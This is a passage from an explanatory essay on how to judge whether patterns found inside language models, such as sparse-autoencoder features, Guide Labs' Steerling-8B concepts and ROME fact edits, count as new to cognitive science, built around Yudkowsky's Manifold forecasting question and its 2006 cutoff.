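# How to Tell Whether a Pattern Found Inside a Language Model Is New to Cognitive Science

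## What is found inside language models, and what "new" can mean

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside trained neural networks. A large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, learns from a very large amount of text to predict missing or upcoming words. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside the network until its predictions improve, and nobody writes its internal rules by hand. What the network learns about spelling or geography, for example, is stored somewhere in those numbers without labels, so researchers have to search for it. Over the past few years, they have become fairly good at picking out single patterns and identifying what many of them represent.

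Most of these patterns stand for something ordinary, such as a famous bridge or the names of the months. Occasionally someone announces a new one. Such announcements are hard to assess because linguists, psychologists and earlier AI researchers have been describing language and thought for a long time, so a pattern that surprises the engineers who found it may already be in another field's textbooks. Assessment is harder still because people use "new" to make at least five different claims, ranging from nearly trivial to very strong.

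### Activations, features and the tools for finding them

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer every token has a list of numbers attached to it, typically thousands of them. That list is the token's activation at that layer. Suppose, to keep things small, that a layer had only three numbers per token, and that four words produced these activations:

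| Word | Activation | Score along (0.6, 0, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| colour | (3, 1, 4) | 5 |
| whilst | (7, 2, 1) | 5 |
| color | (4, 1, −3) | 0 |
| while | (−4, 2, 3) | 0 |

No single position in the list separates the British words from the other two. In the first position, for instance, "color" has a 4, between the 3 for "colour" and the 7 for "whilst". The direction (0.6, 0, 0.8) does separate them. To score a word, we multiply each number in its activation by the corresponding number in the direction and add the results. For "colour" that gives 0.6 × 3 + 0 × 1 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. Both British words score 5, and the other two score 0. A direction like this is a feature, which is a pattern in the activations that responds to one kind of content.

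The linear representation hypothesis holds that networks store meaningful concepts as directions. A related idea, superposition, holds that a network can represent more features than it has numbers per token by using directions that are nearly at right angles to each other. Both are hypotheses, but most methods for finding features rely on them.

A researcher who already suspects that spelling matters can collect British and American words, label them, and train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a chosen property from activations. In the toy layer, the probe would learn a vector close to (0.6, 0, 0.8). A probe can find only properties that the researcher thought to label, so it is poorly suited to discovering unfamiliar ones.

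The sparse autoencoder, or SAE, gets around this by doing without labels. It is a second network, trained on the activations of the first, that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. It might rewrite "colour" as 5 × (0.6, 0, 0.8) + 1 × (0, 1, 0), which adds up to (3, 1, 4) again. In general it approximates an activation x as

x ≈ b + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + …

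where b is a fixed offset, the d's are the dictionary's directions and each f is a strength that cannot fall below zero. Training pushes down two quantities at once, the squared error of the rebuilt activation and a penalty on the total strength in use. The penalty drives most strengths to zero, so that only a handful of features account for any one token.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on activations from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from the AI company Anthropic. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on each token, and the rebuilt activations captured at least 65% of the variation in the originals. One feature responded most strongly to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and also responded to pictures of it. But about 65% of the features in the largest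 dictionary never became active over a sample of 10 million tokens, so the size of a dictionary is a poor guide to how many concepts a model has.

An SAE finds directions but doesn't label them. A person has to read the passages that activate a feature and say what they have in common, or a language model can do this and write an automatic label. Either can be wrong, so Templeton and colleagues checked whether the labelled concept is reliably present when the feature is active, and whether changing the feature changes the model's behaviour in the matching way. The second check is a causal intervention. In the toy layer, one could add five units of the British direction to "color", turning (4, 1, −3) into (7, 1, 1), and see whether the model continues in British spelling. If nothing changes, the direction may be only a by-product of something else.

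Features seldom act alone. A mechanism is a set of connected features or components that together carry out a computation. One feature might activate when a document uses "whilst", and in turn activate another that makes "colour" more likely than "color" three paragraphs later. A claim of novelty can be about what a feature represents or how a mechanism works, and a mechanism may well be unfamiliar even if every feature in it is already known.

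### Human concepts and machine concepts

Been Kim, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, represents human concepts (H) and machine concepts (M) as two overlapping circles. The overlap, M ∩ H, contains the concepts both have. King safety in chess is an example, since researchers have found correlates of it inside chess engines. H − M contains the concepts only people have, and M − H contains those only machines have. In a 2022 talk at a large machine-learning conference, covered in AIhub's *#ICLR2022 invited talk round-up 2* (2022), Kim called for a language in which people and AI systems could communicate. Later papers have reused the circles.

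Kim (2023), in *Alignment and Interpretability*, explains the gap with the Korean word *jeong*, an affection somewhere between liking and love that is never romantic and only grows with time. An outsider can understand the word only after learning a good deal about Korean life. Kim expects the distance between people and machines to be larger, because machines don't share even such basics as having families and wanting to survive. The standard example of M − H is move 37 in the second game of the 2016 match between AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and the champion Lee Sedol. The move astonished commentators. Kim says players can perhaps explain it in hindsight but still don't know how to generalise it.

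In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) include in M − H new connections between concepts that people already have. They distinguish three ways a machine can outperform people: sheer computing power, a new way of reasoning over existing knowledge, and knowledge that people lack. They count only the last two as superhuman knowledge.

How large M − H is, and whether it will last, is open to dispute. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) argues that the gap between the circles should widen again as machines overtake people. The overlap has grown quickly as models have become larger, which could suggest that the circles will merge by themselves, but the paper attributes this growth to machines catching up with people. The argument seems right for game-playing programs. It is less clear for language models,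 which learn largely from human writing and so should overlap with people more than a program that never saw a human game. But human writing is also full of regularities that no writer ever noticed, and a language model could learn those too.

The circles have two weaknesses as a test of novelty. The first is that the size of the overlap depends on how precisely we compare human and model concepts. In 2017 OpenAI reported a "sentiment neuron", a single unit that tracked fairly well whether a text was positive or negative. Hewitt and colleagues prefer to call what it represents sentiment with a small M, because it probably differs from human sentiment in systematic ways. They suspect the same of nearly everything that seems to lie in the overlap. By that standard, every pattern in a model would count as slightly new, and the word "new" would no longer distinguish some patterns from others.

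The other weakness, which matters more here, is that H stands for what people know, and that includes a great deal that no science has written down. Long before anyone described the rule, native speakers of English agreed that "a big red ball" sounds right and "a red big ball" doesn't. A model might contain a pattern that matches a similar habit that linguists have not yet noticed. That pattern would be in M ∩ H and still be new to cognitive science.

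### Five claims that share a word

Somebody who calls a pattern new may be making any of the following claims.

1. It was absent from the labels used in training. The developers never told the model about it, and the model picked it up from the data anyway. To check this, one only has to look at the list of labels.

2. Nobody knew that such models contained it. King safety is an old idea in chess. It was still a finding that AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, had something like it in its network. The news here concerns the model, and the concept itself can be as old as you like.

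3. It was absent from the scientific literature at some date. This claim needs a reference inventory, meaning a stated body of earlier knowledge to compare against, and a cutoff date after which knowledge no longer counts as earlier. One prominent forecasting question puts the cutoff at 2006. A pattern whose content already appears in the inventory is a rediscovery, however independently the model arrived at it. Without an inventory and a date, two people can look at the same pattern, disagree about its novelty, and both be right.

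4. It lacks a word. *Jeong* has no good English equivalent, and Hewitt and colleagues add the Dutch *gezelligheid*, a warm and sociable cosiness. Millions of people have both concepts, so a missing word is weak evidence of a missing idea. Sometimes the oddity lies in the vocabulary alone. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) describes an informal experiment in which researchers trained an invented word to make Gemma, a small Google model, answer in a single sentence. Asked for synonyms of the invented word, Gemma offered "lack". The researchers call this a machine-only synonym. The concept of a one-sentence answer is, of course, perfectly ordinary.

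5. It goes beyond what human experts can do. AlphaZero's chess is the usual example, partly because chess has clear winners and a rating system. In most fields, as Kim points out, it is hard even to say who the best experts are, let alone to verify that they have learned something beyond them. Superior performance doesn't establish a new concept either, since it can come from computing power.

None of these claims implies the others. A pattern can be unnamed and absent from the literature because it is a meaningless quirk of the training data. A list of training labels can also omit a concept that every schoolchild knows.

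### The "novel" concepts of Steerling-8B

In February 2026 the company Guide Labs released Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Guide Labs aims to build models whose inner workings people can read without having to reverse-engineer them. Within days it published *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026), which announces "thousands of novel concepts" in the model, defined there as concepts the model "was never explicitly trained to learn".

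In an ordinary model the final activation goes directly to the part that chooses the output. Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025), in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, describe a design that cuts this path and puts a concept module in between. For each token the module gives every concept in its stock a strength between 0 and 1, multiplies the concept's own vector by that strength, and adds up the results. The output is then computed from the sum. Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) writes the sum as

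h̄ = k̂ + û + ε

where k̂ gathers the known concepts, û the discovered ones, and ε whatever is left over.

Guide Labs annotated the training text beforehand with about 33,000 known concepts, marking passages as containing, say, legal language or an apology, and trained the model to detect them. The roughly 100,000 discovered concepts had no annotations. Training shaped them in two ways. It penalised statistical overlap between the known and the discovered part, and it trained the discovered part to match what remained of the original activation after subtracting the known concepts.

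This design more or less guarantees that a discovered concept is one the label list left out. Text surely has some regularities that 33,000 labels fail to cover, so the design will yield concepts that are new relative to the labels. It does not compare those concepts with what people know.

To find out what a discovered concept stands for, Guide Labs looks up which tokens its vector promotes most, and gives it a name if those tokens share a recognisable theme. Some of the published examples, with a selection of their tokens:

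| Guide Labs' name | Some of the top tokens | Where it was already familiar |
|---|---|---|
| British vs American English | favour, colour, analyse, whilst, centre | Dictionaries and style guides |
| Second-Person Pronouns Across Languages | you, vous, 你, Ihnen, usted, thou | Grammatical person |
| Modal Verbs of Possibility | can, may, might, must, should | Modality |
| Possessive Determiners | their, your, my, thy | School grammars, under the same name |
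| Hyphenated Compound Modifiers | -year, -minute, -mile, -pound | Compounding, in the study of word formation |
| Negation Meets Commerce | hasn, wasn, affordable, supermarket, delicious | No obvious counterpart |

Any linguist would recognise the first five. In its comment on the modal verbs, Guide Labs praises a clean concept for "epistemic modality", the linguists' term for how speakers express what may or must be the case, so it needed existing vocabulary to describe its finding. It is also not very surprising that a language model groups "you" with its counterparts in at least five other languages, because Templeton and colleagues had already reported many features in Claude 3 Sonnet that respond to one concept across languages. The categories on the list are not new, but the list offers some evidence that they can be learned from text without labels, which is of interest to anyone who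 studies how language is learned.

Guide Labs defined "novel concepts", so none of this shows that its claim is false. But the same post opens by asking what lets language models solve open problems in mathematics, and where in AlphaGo the insight behind move 37 came from. After that opening, readers will probably expect a novel concept to be something from M − H, but the post uses the term for concepts such as British spelling.

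The method would also struggle to report anything from M − H, because a concept gets a name only if its top tokens cluster around a theme that a person recognises. A truly alien concept would look like a jumble and go unnamed. The quality scores have the same problem. On Guide Labs' measure of coherence, the known concepts mostly score around 0.35 to 0.45 and the discovered ones around 0.20 to 0.30, though the two groups overlap considerably. The company suggests that the lack of curated labels may explain the gap. Noise would also lower the scores, and so, quite possibly, would concepts that are coherent in a way people don't see.

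That makes the odd blends the most interesting entries on the list. Guide Labs also found "Question + Difficulty", which groups question marks with "daunting", "heartbreaking" and "Murder", and "Business & Media Agents", which groups line endings with advertisers and economists. These could be real categories that people have no use for, but it seems at least as likely that each combines two unrelated patterns, and a list of top tokens isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

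### The order of the questions

The first question about a pattern like "Negation Meets Commerce" is whether it is real, meaning that it holds up under other methods and that changing it changes the model's output as predicted. Whether anyone has described it before comes second, because if the blend is an accident of how the dictionary was divided, there is no pattern to call new.

The next step is to say what the pattern is, because the description alone can change whether it is judged new. Guide Labs glosses the blend "Negation Meets Commerce" with the example "isn't it wonderful/affordable/sustainable?" The blend sounds unfamiliar under that name, but if it were called "rhetorical questions in advertising copy", it would sound like something taught in a first-year rhetoric course. Both names fit the gloss, and we could choose between them only with a description precise enough to predict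 new cases.

Only then does it make sense to ask whether the pattern was already known, by comparing its description with a reference inventory up to a cutoff date. Whether it is useful is a separate question that comes last. Schut and colleagues include usefulness in their definition of a concept, as a unit of knowledge that helps whoever receives it to solve a task. For example, a person who has grasped what a beak is can use it to identify birds. That definition suits a search for things worth teaching to chess grandmasters. It is safer to judge novelty separately from usefulness, because a pattern can be real, well described and unprecedented but still of little use, for example if it only reflects a punctuation habit on one website in the training data.

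## The forecasting question that set 2006 as the cutoff

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher and writer known for his warnings about advanced AI, chose the 2006 cutoff for a question on Manifold, a forecasting site where people bet play money called mana (Ṁ) on future events. *A Manifold Market Leaked the AI Extinction Statement* explains that traders buy YES or NO shares, and prices move with the current probability. A price of 30% means roughly that traders collectively see a 30% chance of YES.

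In the title of his forecasting question, Yudkowsky asks whether we will have transparency into "any useful internal pattern" by the end of 2026. The pattern must be inside a large language model, and its "semantics" must have been unfamiliar to AI and cognitive science in 2006. The question had 802 traders by mid-December 2025. Yudkowsky's examples make it useful here, and most of them are of things that would not count.

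### Moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome

He starts from an experiment on stored facts. In *Locating and Editing Factual Knowledge in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) treat a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Megan Rapinoe, plays sport professionally, soccer). To find where a model stores such a fact, they ran the model on a sentence like "Megan Rapinoe plays the sport of" and saved the activations. They then ran the model again with noise added to the name, so that it got the sport wrong, and put the saved activations back one at a time to see which restored the right answer.

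Across 1,000 statements, the effect stood out in two places. One was the end of the sentence, just before the model produces the answer, as expected. The other was the last token of the subject's name, where the effect depended on the MLP modules of the middle layers (an MLP module is the part of a layer that processes each token separately).

If the fact really sits in those modules, rewriting one of them should rewrite the fact. Meng and colleagues' editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats a module's weight matrix W as a lookup table. A vector k that stands for the subject goes in as the key, and a vector v that stands for what the model knows about the subject comes out, so that v = Wk. To make the module return a new value v\* for the key k\*, ROME replaces W with

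Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

Here C summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text, which helps limit damage to other entries, and Λ is a vector chosen so that Ŵk\* = v\*.

A toy version without C shows the idea. Suppose the key for the Eiffel Tower is (1, 0) and the key for the Louvre is (0, 1), and the outputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) mean Paris and Rome. A matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 0) returns Paris for both buildings. Adding a matrix with rows (−1, 0) and (1, 0) gives a matrix with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). This new matrix returns Rome for the Eiffel Tower and still returns Paris for the Louvre.

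Meng and colleagues made an edit of this kind to GPT-J, a language model with six billion parameters. When asked how to get from Berlin to the Eiffel Tower, the edited model recommended a train to Rome. In response to another prompt, it placed the tower opposite the Vatican. Neither prompt looked much like the sentence used for the edit, which suggests that the model had learned more than a string of words. The later version of the paper, *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, contrasts this with edits to the attention mechanism near the end of the computation, which had some success on the original sentence but failed completely on paraphrases.

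However, *But is it really in Rome?*, a post on the forum LessWrong that tested ROME mostly on the smaller model GPT-2, found that the new fact appears only when the prompt contains the words "Eiffel Tower". When the statement was reversed and the name left out, the model produced text about the Colosseum. When the prompt was about Paris, the output still placed the tower there. Edits about people had the same limit. After an edit that made French Jeff Bezos's mother tongue, the model's output reflected the change whenever his name appeared, but not reliably when the prompt used "founder of Amazon" instead.

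### Why Yudkowsky counts the stored fact as old

Early AI programs stored facts as symbols that programmers wrote by hand, an approach nicknamed GOFAI, for "good old-fashioned AI". Such a program could contain the entry in(Eiffel-Tower, Rome). Yudkowsky argues that Meng and colleagues found the same crude idea inside GPT-J, a language model. He grants that GPT-J probably does more with the fact, since it can give directions from Berlin. But the experiment didn't show how the model works out directions, which he would like to see explained.

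The edited model stores the fact differently from a GOFAI formula. A symbolic program can use a single entry to answer both "Where is the Eiffel Tower?" and "What is in Rome?", but the edited model needed the tower's name before it could use the new fact. This kind of storage isn't new either, because Meng and colleagues trace the one-way lookup table to work on associative memory by Kohonen and Anderson, both from 1972. Yudkowsky's verdict still holds because the content of the fact and the general method of storing it are both older than 2006, though he didn't give this reason.

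He rules out several other discoveries in advance, some of which nobody had yet made in a language model, as far as he knew:

| Excluded pattern | What it is | Yudkowsky's reason |
|---|---|---|
| A stored fact | An entry such as in(Eiffel-Tower, Rome) | AI pioneers could and did represent such facts |
| Spatial coordinates | A position for the tower and a boundary for France | Video games used them long before 2006 |
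| Linear regression | Fitting a straight-line relationship to data | Known in 2006, even if people called it "statistical learning" and not GOFAI |
| k-nearest neighbours | Classifying a case by the most similar known cases | The same |
| Principal component analysis | Summarising data by the directions in which it varies most | The same |
| Temporal-difference learning | Learning from the gap between successive predictions of reward | Also known by 2006, and algorithms from neuroscience count as known too |

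The entry on coordinates is the most informative. Yudkowsky writes that finding them inside a language model would be a mighty triumph but still wouldn't count. He therefore separates the difficulty of a discovery from the novelty of what it uncovers. A trader later posted a link to a paper under his remark that nobody had found such coordinates, but even a perfect demonstration would not change the answer.

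### What each part of the wording demands

A YES requires a discovery that meets several conditions at once.

1. "By the end of 2026". Someone must have made the discovery by then. Yudkowsky writes "anyone", so a secret finding inside a company would seem to qualify, though he could hardly rule on something he had never heard of.

2. "Within a Large Language Model". This excludes the chess concepts of AlphaZero, however new they may be. It also excludes facts about language models that no model contains. One trader asked why scaling laws, the regular relationships between a model's size, training and performance, don't count. They may well be new, but they describe models from the outside.

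3. "Transparency". People must understand the pattern, and knowing which weights take part is not enough. A feature that reliably changes a model's behaviour, but that nobody can describe, would fail here.

4. "Useful". This word appears in the title and Yudkowsky never explains it. He could mean useful to the model or useful to us. The first reading fits better, because he writes elsewhere in the description about representations that support a model's abilities. The author of another Manifold question, *By 2028 will we be able to identify distinct submodules/algorithms within LLMs?*, avoids the ambiguity by asking for proof that the model uses what researchers found. If the discovery is a sorting routine, for example, reversing the routine should make the model sort backwards.

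5. "Semantics". Yudkowsky applies this to methods as well as to content, since he discusses nearest neighbours and regression under the same heading as facts about France. Both features and mechanisms can therefore qualify.

6. "Unfamiliar to AI and cognitive science in 2006". Yudkowsky calls the year an arbitrary choice for a time before the rise of deep learning, the training of many-layered networks behind today's models. Taken literally, the condition has some odd results. A pattern that psychologists first described in 2012 would count as new if researchers then found it in a language model. So would a pattern that every musicologist knew in 1950, as long as nobody in AI or cognitive science did.

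The third and sixth conditions are hard to meet together. We can only understand a pattern by describing it, and we have to describe it mostly in words that existed before 2006. The better we describe it, the more likely somebody is to say the idea was already familiar.

Near the end of the description, Yudkowsky adds a paragraph on intent, which applies "if relevant". The idea behind the question, he explains, is that by the end of 2026 nobody will have any inkling of the cognition that lets language models do much more than the AI of 2006. His examples include inventing funny jokes, holding a realistic conversation and doing intellectual labour. This looks like a seventh condition, that the pattern must help to explain an ability that older AI lacked, and it can conflict with the title. Suppose researchers find that a model adds two numbers by a method no one has seen before. The new method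 favours YES under the title, but computers could add long before 2006, which favours NO under the paragraph on intent.

### His rulings and the traders' opinions

The comments help with some of these ambiguities if we separate the judge's answers from everyone else's. The trader Victor Levoso asked Yudkowsky for the simplest behaviour that would produce a YES if we fully understood it. Yudkowsky answered "Being able to talk like a person", because no earlier algorithm could do it and nobody knows why a language model's parameters can. Manifold added a summary of this answer to the question's description in late January 2025.

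Talking like a person is not a very helpful example, because it involves grammar, memory, tact and much else, and no single pattern is likely to explain it. Levoso, who had been studying small models that play chess, asked for something narrow enough to work on. He suggested that some code-writing tasks might count, but worried that planning in a chess model might not, since people already knew how to build chess programs. By December 2025, no narrower example had appeared in the thread.

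In a second, more precise exchange, David Johnston asked about causal models, which represent what causes what. These models rely on the notion of an intervention, which means setting a variable instead of only observing it. When we see a barometer fall, we expect rain, but pushing the needle down doesn't make it rain. Johnston asked whether it would matter if researchers extracted much better causal models from a language model, and whether a modestly different notion of intervention would matter. He guessed "no" to the first and "maybe" to the second.

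On the first point, the judge wanted to hear more about what "better" meant, but said that if researchers had only distilled knowledge into a known format, they would not have "found and understood a new algorithm". On the second, he said that a different notion of intervention, or even a more compact way of representing interventions, "definitely counts".

This is probably the most useful ruling in the thread. It means that a large body of new facts can fail while a small improvement to an old idea succeeds. It is also hard to reconcile with the example of talking like a person, because a slightly more compact representation of interventions would be a modest result that left most of human conversation unexplained. Read alone, this ruling suggests a much lower standard than the answer to Levoso does.

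In another comment, a trader who held NO shares at the time wrote that the discovery must also teach us something about semantic representations in general that people didn't know in 2006. This may have been Yudkowsky, who also held NO shares for a while, but it may equally have been another trader giving their own reading, so treating the comment as a rule would be risky.

The remaining comments are opinions, which do not bind the judge. Traders suggested candidates including an optimisation method that small transformers learn and a mechanism by which models keep track of which attribute belongs to which entity. Another trader dismissed the second as something good old-fashioned AI (GOFAI) already did with expressions like lives(Alice, Paris).

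Two of the opinions raise a serious problem with the question. One trader wondered whether everything in a language model might consist of a dozen or so known parts, leaving only their organisation to judge. Levoso, who described himself as the top YES bettor, went further in the comments on Yudkowsky's question. He wrote that if we came to understand completely how language models do what GOFAI couldn't, and the answer was still NO, he would conclude that the idea of a pattern unknown in 2006 was probably not coherent.

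That seems a little too strong. The notion could be coherent even if all the parts turned out to be old. But Levoso is right that this outcome would be strange, and we can avoid it by counting new arrangements of old parts as new. People usually do this with algorithms. Quicksort, a standard method for sorting a list, works by comparing and swapping items. Neither operation had to be invented, but quicksort was still a new algorithm when Tony Hoare published it in 1961. Yudkowsky's reply to Johnston mentions a new algorithm, which suggests that he would agree, though he hasn't said how new the arrangement must be.

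### The price, and what it measures

The price of YES fell over the course of 2025. At some point before that year, a trader had bought YES at 46%.

| Date | Price of YES | Traders | Total trading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January 2025 | 30% | 781 | Ṁ370k |
| Later in 2025 | 26% | 789 | Ṁ400k |
| 24 November 2025 | 20% | 799 | Ṁ430k |
| 14 December 2025 | 11% | 802 | Ṁ470k |

It is tempting to conclude that traders were losing faith in interpretability, but a price like this should fall anyway as the deadline approaches. Suppose that a qualifying discovery is equally likely in every month. Yudkowsky's question stood at 30% with 23 months to go, and by late November about 13.2 months remained. The price should then have been

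1 − (1 − 0.30)^(13.2/23) ≈ 18.5%

The question's actual price on 24 November was 20%, so the passing of time is enough to explain the fall up to that point. The fall wasn't smooth, and at one stage in 2025 a single purchase of Ṁ3,000 raised the price from 32% to 35%. In the three weeks after 24 November the price dropped to 11%, and time alone accounts for only about one percentage point of that drop. Just three new traders joined in those weeks, so the rest probably came from people who already held shares, and it isn't clear what changed their minds.

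The 11% forecast is also nearly a year old, and less than a month remains before the deadline. It can't reflect any discovery from 2026, so it is out of date.

Even a fresh price would need careful reading, because it combines the chance that somebody makes a suitable discovery with the chance that Yudkowsky accepts it. A trader could arrive at about 11% by putting the first chance at 50% and the second at 22%, or by putting them at 12% and 90%. The same price could therefore come from someone who is fairly optimistic about interpretability or from someone who is not.

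### Settling it by one person's judgement

Yudkowsky says openly that the outcome depends on his personal judgement. Manifold is meant to work this way. In *Create a prediction market in two minutes on Manifold*, its founders describe a site where people think up a question and then decide the outcome themselves. A commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten defended the practice when discussing a question about an explosion at a hospital in Gaza. The commenter argued that relying on one person's assessment of the evidence isn't a problem in itself, because traders can judge whether that person is fair.

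There is a better argument for relying on a person's judgment in this case, because nobody has an agreed test for whether an idea was familiar to a whole field in a given year, and any mechanical rule would be a crude substitute. A rule that only required the word "novel" in a paper's abstract, for example, would have let through the Steerling-8B concepts, including the one for British spelling. A person can recognize when an unforeseen case misses the point of the question. Yudkowsky's list of exclusions and his replies also give traders more guidance than many judges provide.

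*Will researchers extract a novel program from the weights of an LLM*, written with Yudkowsky's question in mind, asked for a technique that could translate an algorithm from a model's weights into an ordinary programming language, such as C or Python. That is easier to verify, but a technique could pass by extracting an algorithm found in a 1970s textbook unless someone decides what "novel" means, which brings back the original difficulty.

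A single judge may be biased. Yudkowsky partly addressed this by selling his shares, including Ṁ564 of NO, to avoid any appearance of a conflict of interest. *Will top open-weight LLMs in 2025 reason opaquely?* has detailed criteria and leaves only the cases that remain doubtful to its author's judgement. Its author also promised not to trade at all because of "the discretion involved".

Yudkowsky has a strong public position on interpretability, which selling shares doesn't remove. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a page on the website for his book with Nate Soares, puts interpretability somewhere between 1/50th and 1/5,000th of the way to where it would need to be. The same page describes how, in late 2024, the research lab Transluce investigated why a small Llama model answered that 9.11 was bigger than 9.9. Some of the strongest activations were related to dates, the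 September 11 attacks and Bible verses. As a date or a verse number, 9.11 comes after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed the activations for dates and Bible verses, the model got the answer right. Yudkowsky applauded hard because he had never seen anyone debug a language model's thought so directly, but he also wrote that it brought people no closer to understanding how these models talk like a person.

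That reaction fits his exclusions. Dates and Bible verses are old categories, so the result would presumably fail his test however clever the method was. His reaction suggests that he applies his standard consistently, which matters more for a fair ruling than whether he is hopeful about the field. The standard is demanding, though, and a judge with a different view of interpretability might set a different one in good faith.

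The more serious weakness is the word "familiar", which an unbiased judge would find just as hard to apply. Suppose a pattern in a language model closely resembles an idea from a single 1987 conference paper that hardly anyone read. One judge could reasonably say that cognitive science already had the idea, while another could reasonably say that a field isn't familiar with something nearly all its members have never heard of. Yudkowsky's exclusions don't help us choose between these readings, because he took them all from well-known work.

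The verdict also depends on how finely we describe a pattern, as it did with "Negation Meets Commerce". Yudkowsky judged the Eiffel Tower fact at a coarse level, as the idea that one thing is in another, and didn't ask whether the numbers in GPT-J had a precedent. But he also ruled that a more compact representation of interventions would count, which requires a finer comparison because the idea of an intervention is old. Traders can't tell from these two cases which level Yudkowsky would use for the next candidate.

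## Showing that a pattern exists and that the model uses it

A candidate for Yudkowsky's question has to be a pattern inside a language model. A feature from a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is at first only a pattern inside a second network, trained to copy the model's activations. The copy is often good enough for the feature to reflect something in the model. But training the SAE has side effects, and some of them produce strange-looking features, so anyone who searches for new ideas by looking for strange features may find these side effects instead.

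### What the training rewards

Training an SAE makes the following loss as small as possible on average, where x̂ is the rebuilt copy of the activation x:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·(f₁(x) + f₂(x) + …)

The first term is the squared error of the copy, and the second is the penalty on the strengths f. The researcher chooses λ, which sets how heavily each unit of strength is penalized. A high λ leaves few features active and makes the copy worse. The dictionary's directions all have length one, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty simply by making the directions longer and the strengths smaller. Each strength is fᵢ(x) = max(0, wᵢ·x + cᵢ), where training also sets wᵢ and cᵢ. The max(0, …) function, called ReLU, turns negative results into zero. TopK, a popular variant, drops the penalty and keeps only the K largest strengths for each token.

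The penalty can favour features that the model doesn't have. In the toy layer, the SAE rebuilt "colour", or (3, 1, 4), from two features with strengths 5 and 1. The copy was perfect, so the loss was just the penalty, 6λ. A single feature along (3, 1, 4) would need a strength of about 5.1, the length of that vector, so the loss would fall to about 5.1λ. This merged feature has a lower loss even if the model keeps the two parts separate and uses them for different things. But it takes up a place in the dictionary, so merging lowers the overall loss only when the parts often occur together. When they do, the SAE learns a feature that seems to stand for an odd compound idea.

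Peng, Kleinberg and Garg give an example of a blend in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026). They trained dictionaries on a Google embedding model, which turns a whole text into one list of numbers. In a dictionary of 4,096 features, one feature responded both to mathematical transformations and to the question of whether Autobots are stronger than Decepticons, the two groups of robots in the *Transformers* films. In a dictionary of 131,072 features, the film franchise and the electrical transformer each had a separate feature.

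The loss also has no term for whether the directions are the ones the model uses. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how much this matters using synthetic activations whose true features they knew. They mixed 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time, and trained four types of SAE on the result. When some features were far more common than others, as in real text, all four types captured about 71% of the variation, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features and TopK recovered 43%. The recovered features were almost all among the most common. SAEs may do better on real activations, but this result is a reason for caution when using them to search for new concepts, because a concept that nobody has noticed may well be rare.

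### Concepts with the wrong shape

The type of SAE also affects which concepts it can isolate. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) derives this from the region of activation space in which each feature is active. A ReLU feature is active everywhere on one side of a flat boundary. Suppose a model stored temperature along a single direction, with cold at one end, hot at the other and warm in between. A single ReLU feature could isolate cold or hot, but not warm, because whichever side of a flat boundary contained warm would also contain cold or hot.

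A TopK dictionary keeps only the K strongest features for each token, so the region where each feature is active is shaped more like a wedge. This lets TopK separate some concepts that ReLU can't, provided they lie at different angles. But because TopK gives every token the same number of active features, it is poorly suited to cases where some concepts need one direction and others need several. Hindupur and colleagues therefore argue that switching SAE types can expose some concepts and hide others. If only one type finds a pattern, that is a reason for more checks, but it doesn't prove the pattern false.

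A model may represent some concepts as curves or curved surfaces, which mathematicians call manifolds, rather than as directions. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied how Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta, represents things that vary continuously or in a cycle. Its activations for the days of the week lay roughly on a loop, with neighbouring days next to each other. Its activations for ages, temperatures and colours also formed curves or curved surfaces.

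To check whether the model used these shapes, the researchers moved activations step by step from the average position for one value to the average position for the next, for instance from Wednesday to Thursday. The probabilities of the model's answers changed smoothly along the way, which is good evidence that the model uses the curve.

An SAE has only straight directions with which to describe a curve. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three outcomes:

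- In capture, a small fixed group of features spans the whole curve, and their strengths vary as one moves along it.
- In shattering, each feature covers its own stretch and is mostly inactive elsewhere.
- In dilution, many overlapping features share the curve, and no small group accounts for it.

The SAEs trained on Llama mostly ended up in dilution. On the curve for years, many features became active once every ten years and others tracked the decade. Together, these features look like parts of an ordinary calendar, but someone who found only the one for, say, years ending in 7 might think the model had its own strange way of grouping years.

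The researchers therefore searched for groups of features. They fitted a statistical model of which pairs tend to be active together, or to exclude each other, after allowing for how common each feature is. This recovered the groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and found a previously unreported one for the degree of measurement error in scientific text. Scientists have calculated measurement error since at least Gauss's time, so this is a discovery about the language model more than a new concept. But the method could in principle find an unfamiliar concept that no single feature shows.

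### Training the dictionary again

Training an SAE starts from random numbers, which depend on a setting called the seed. If a feature comes from the model, we hope to find it again with another seed.

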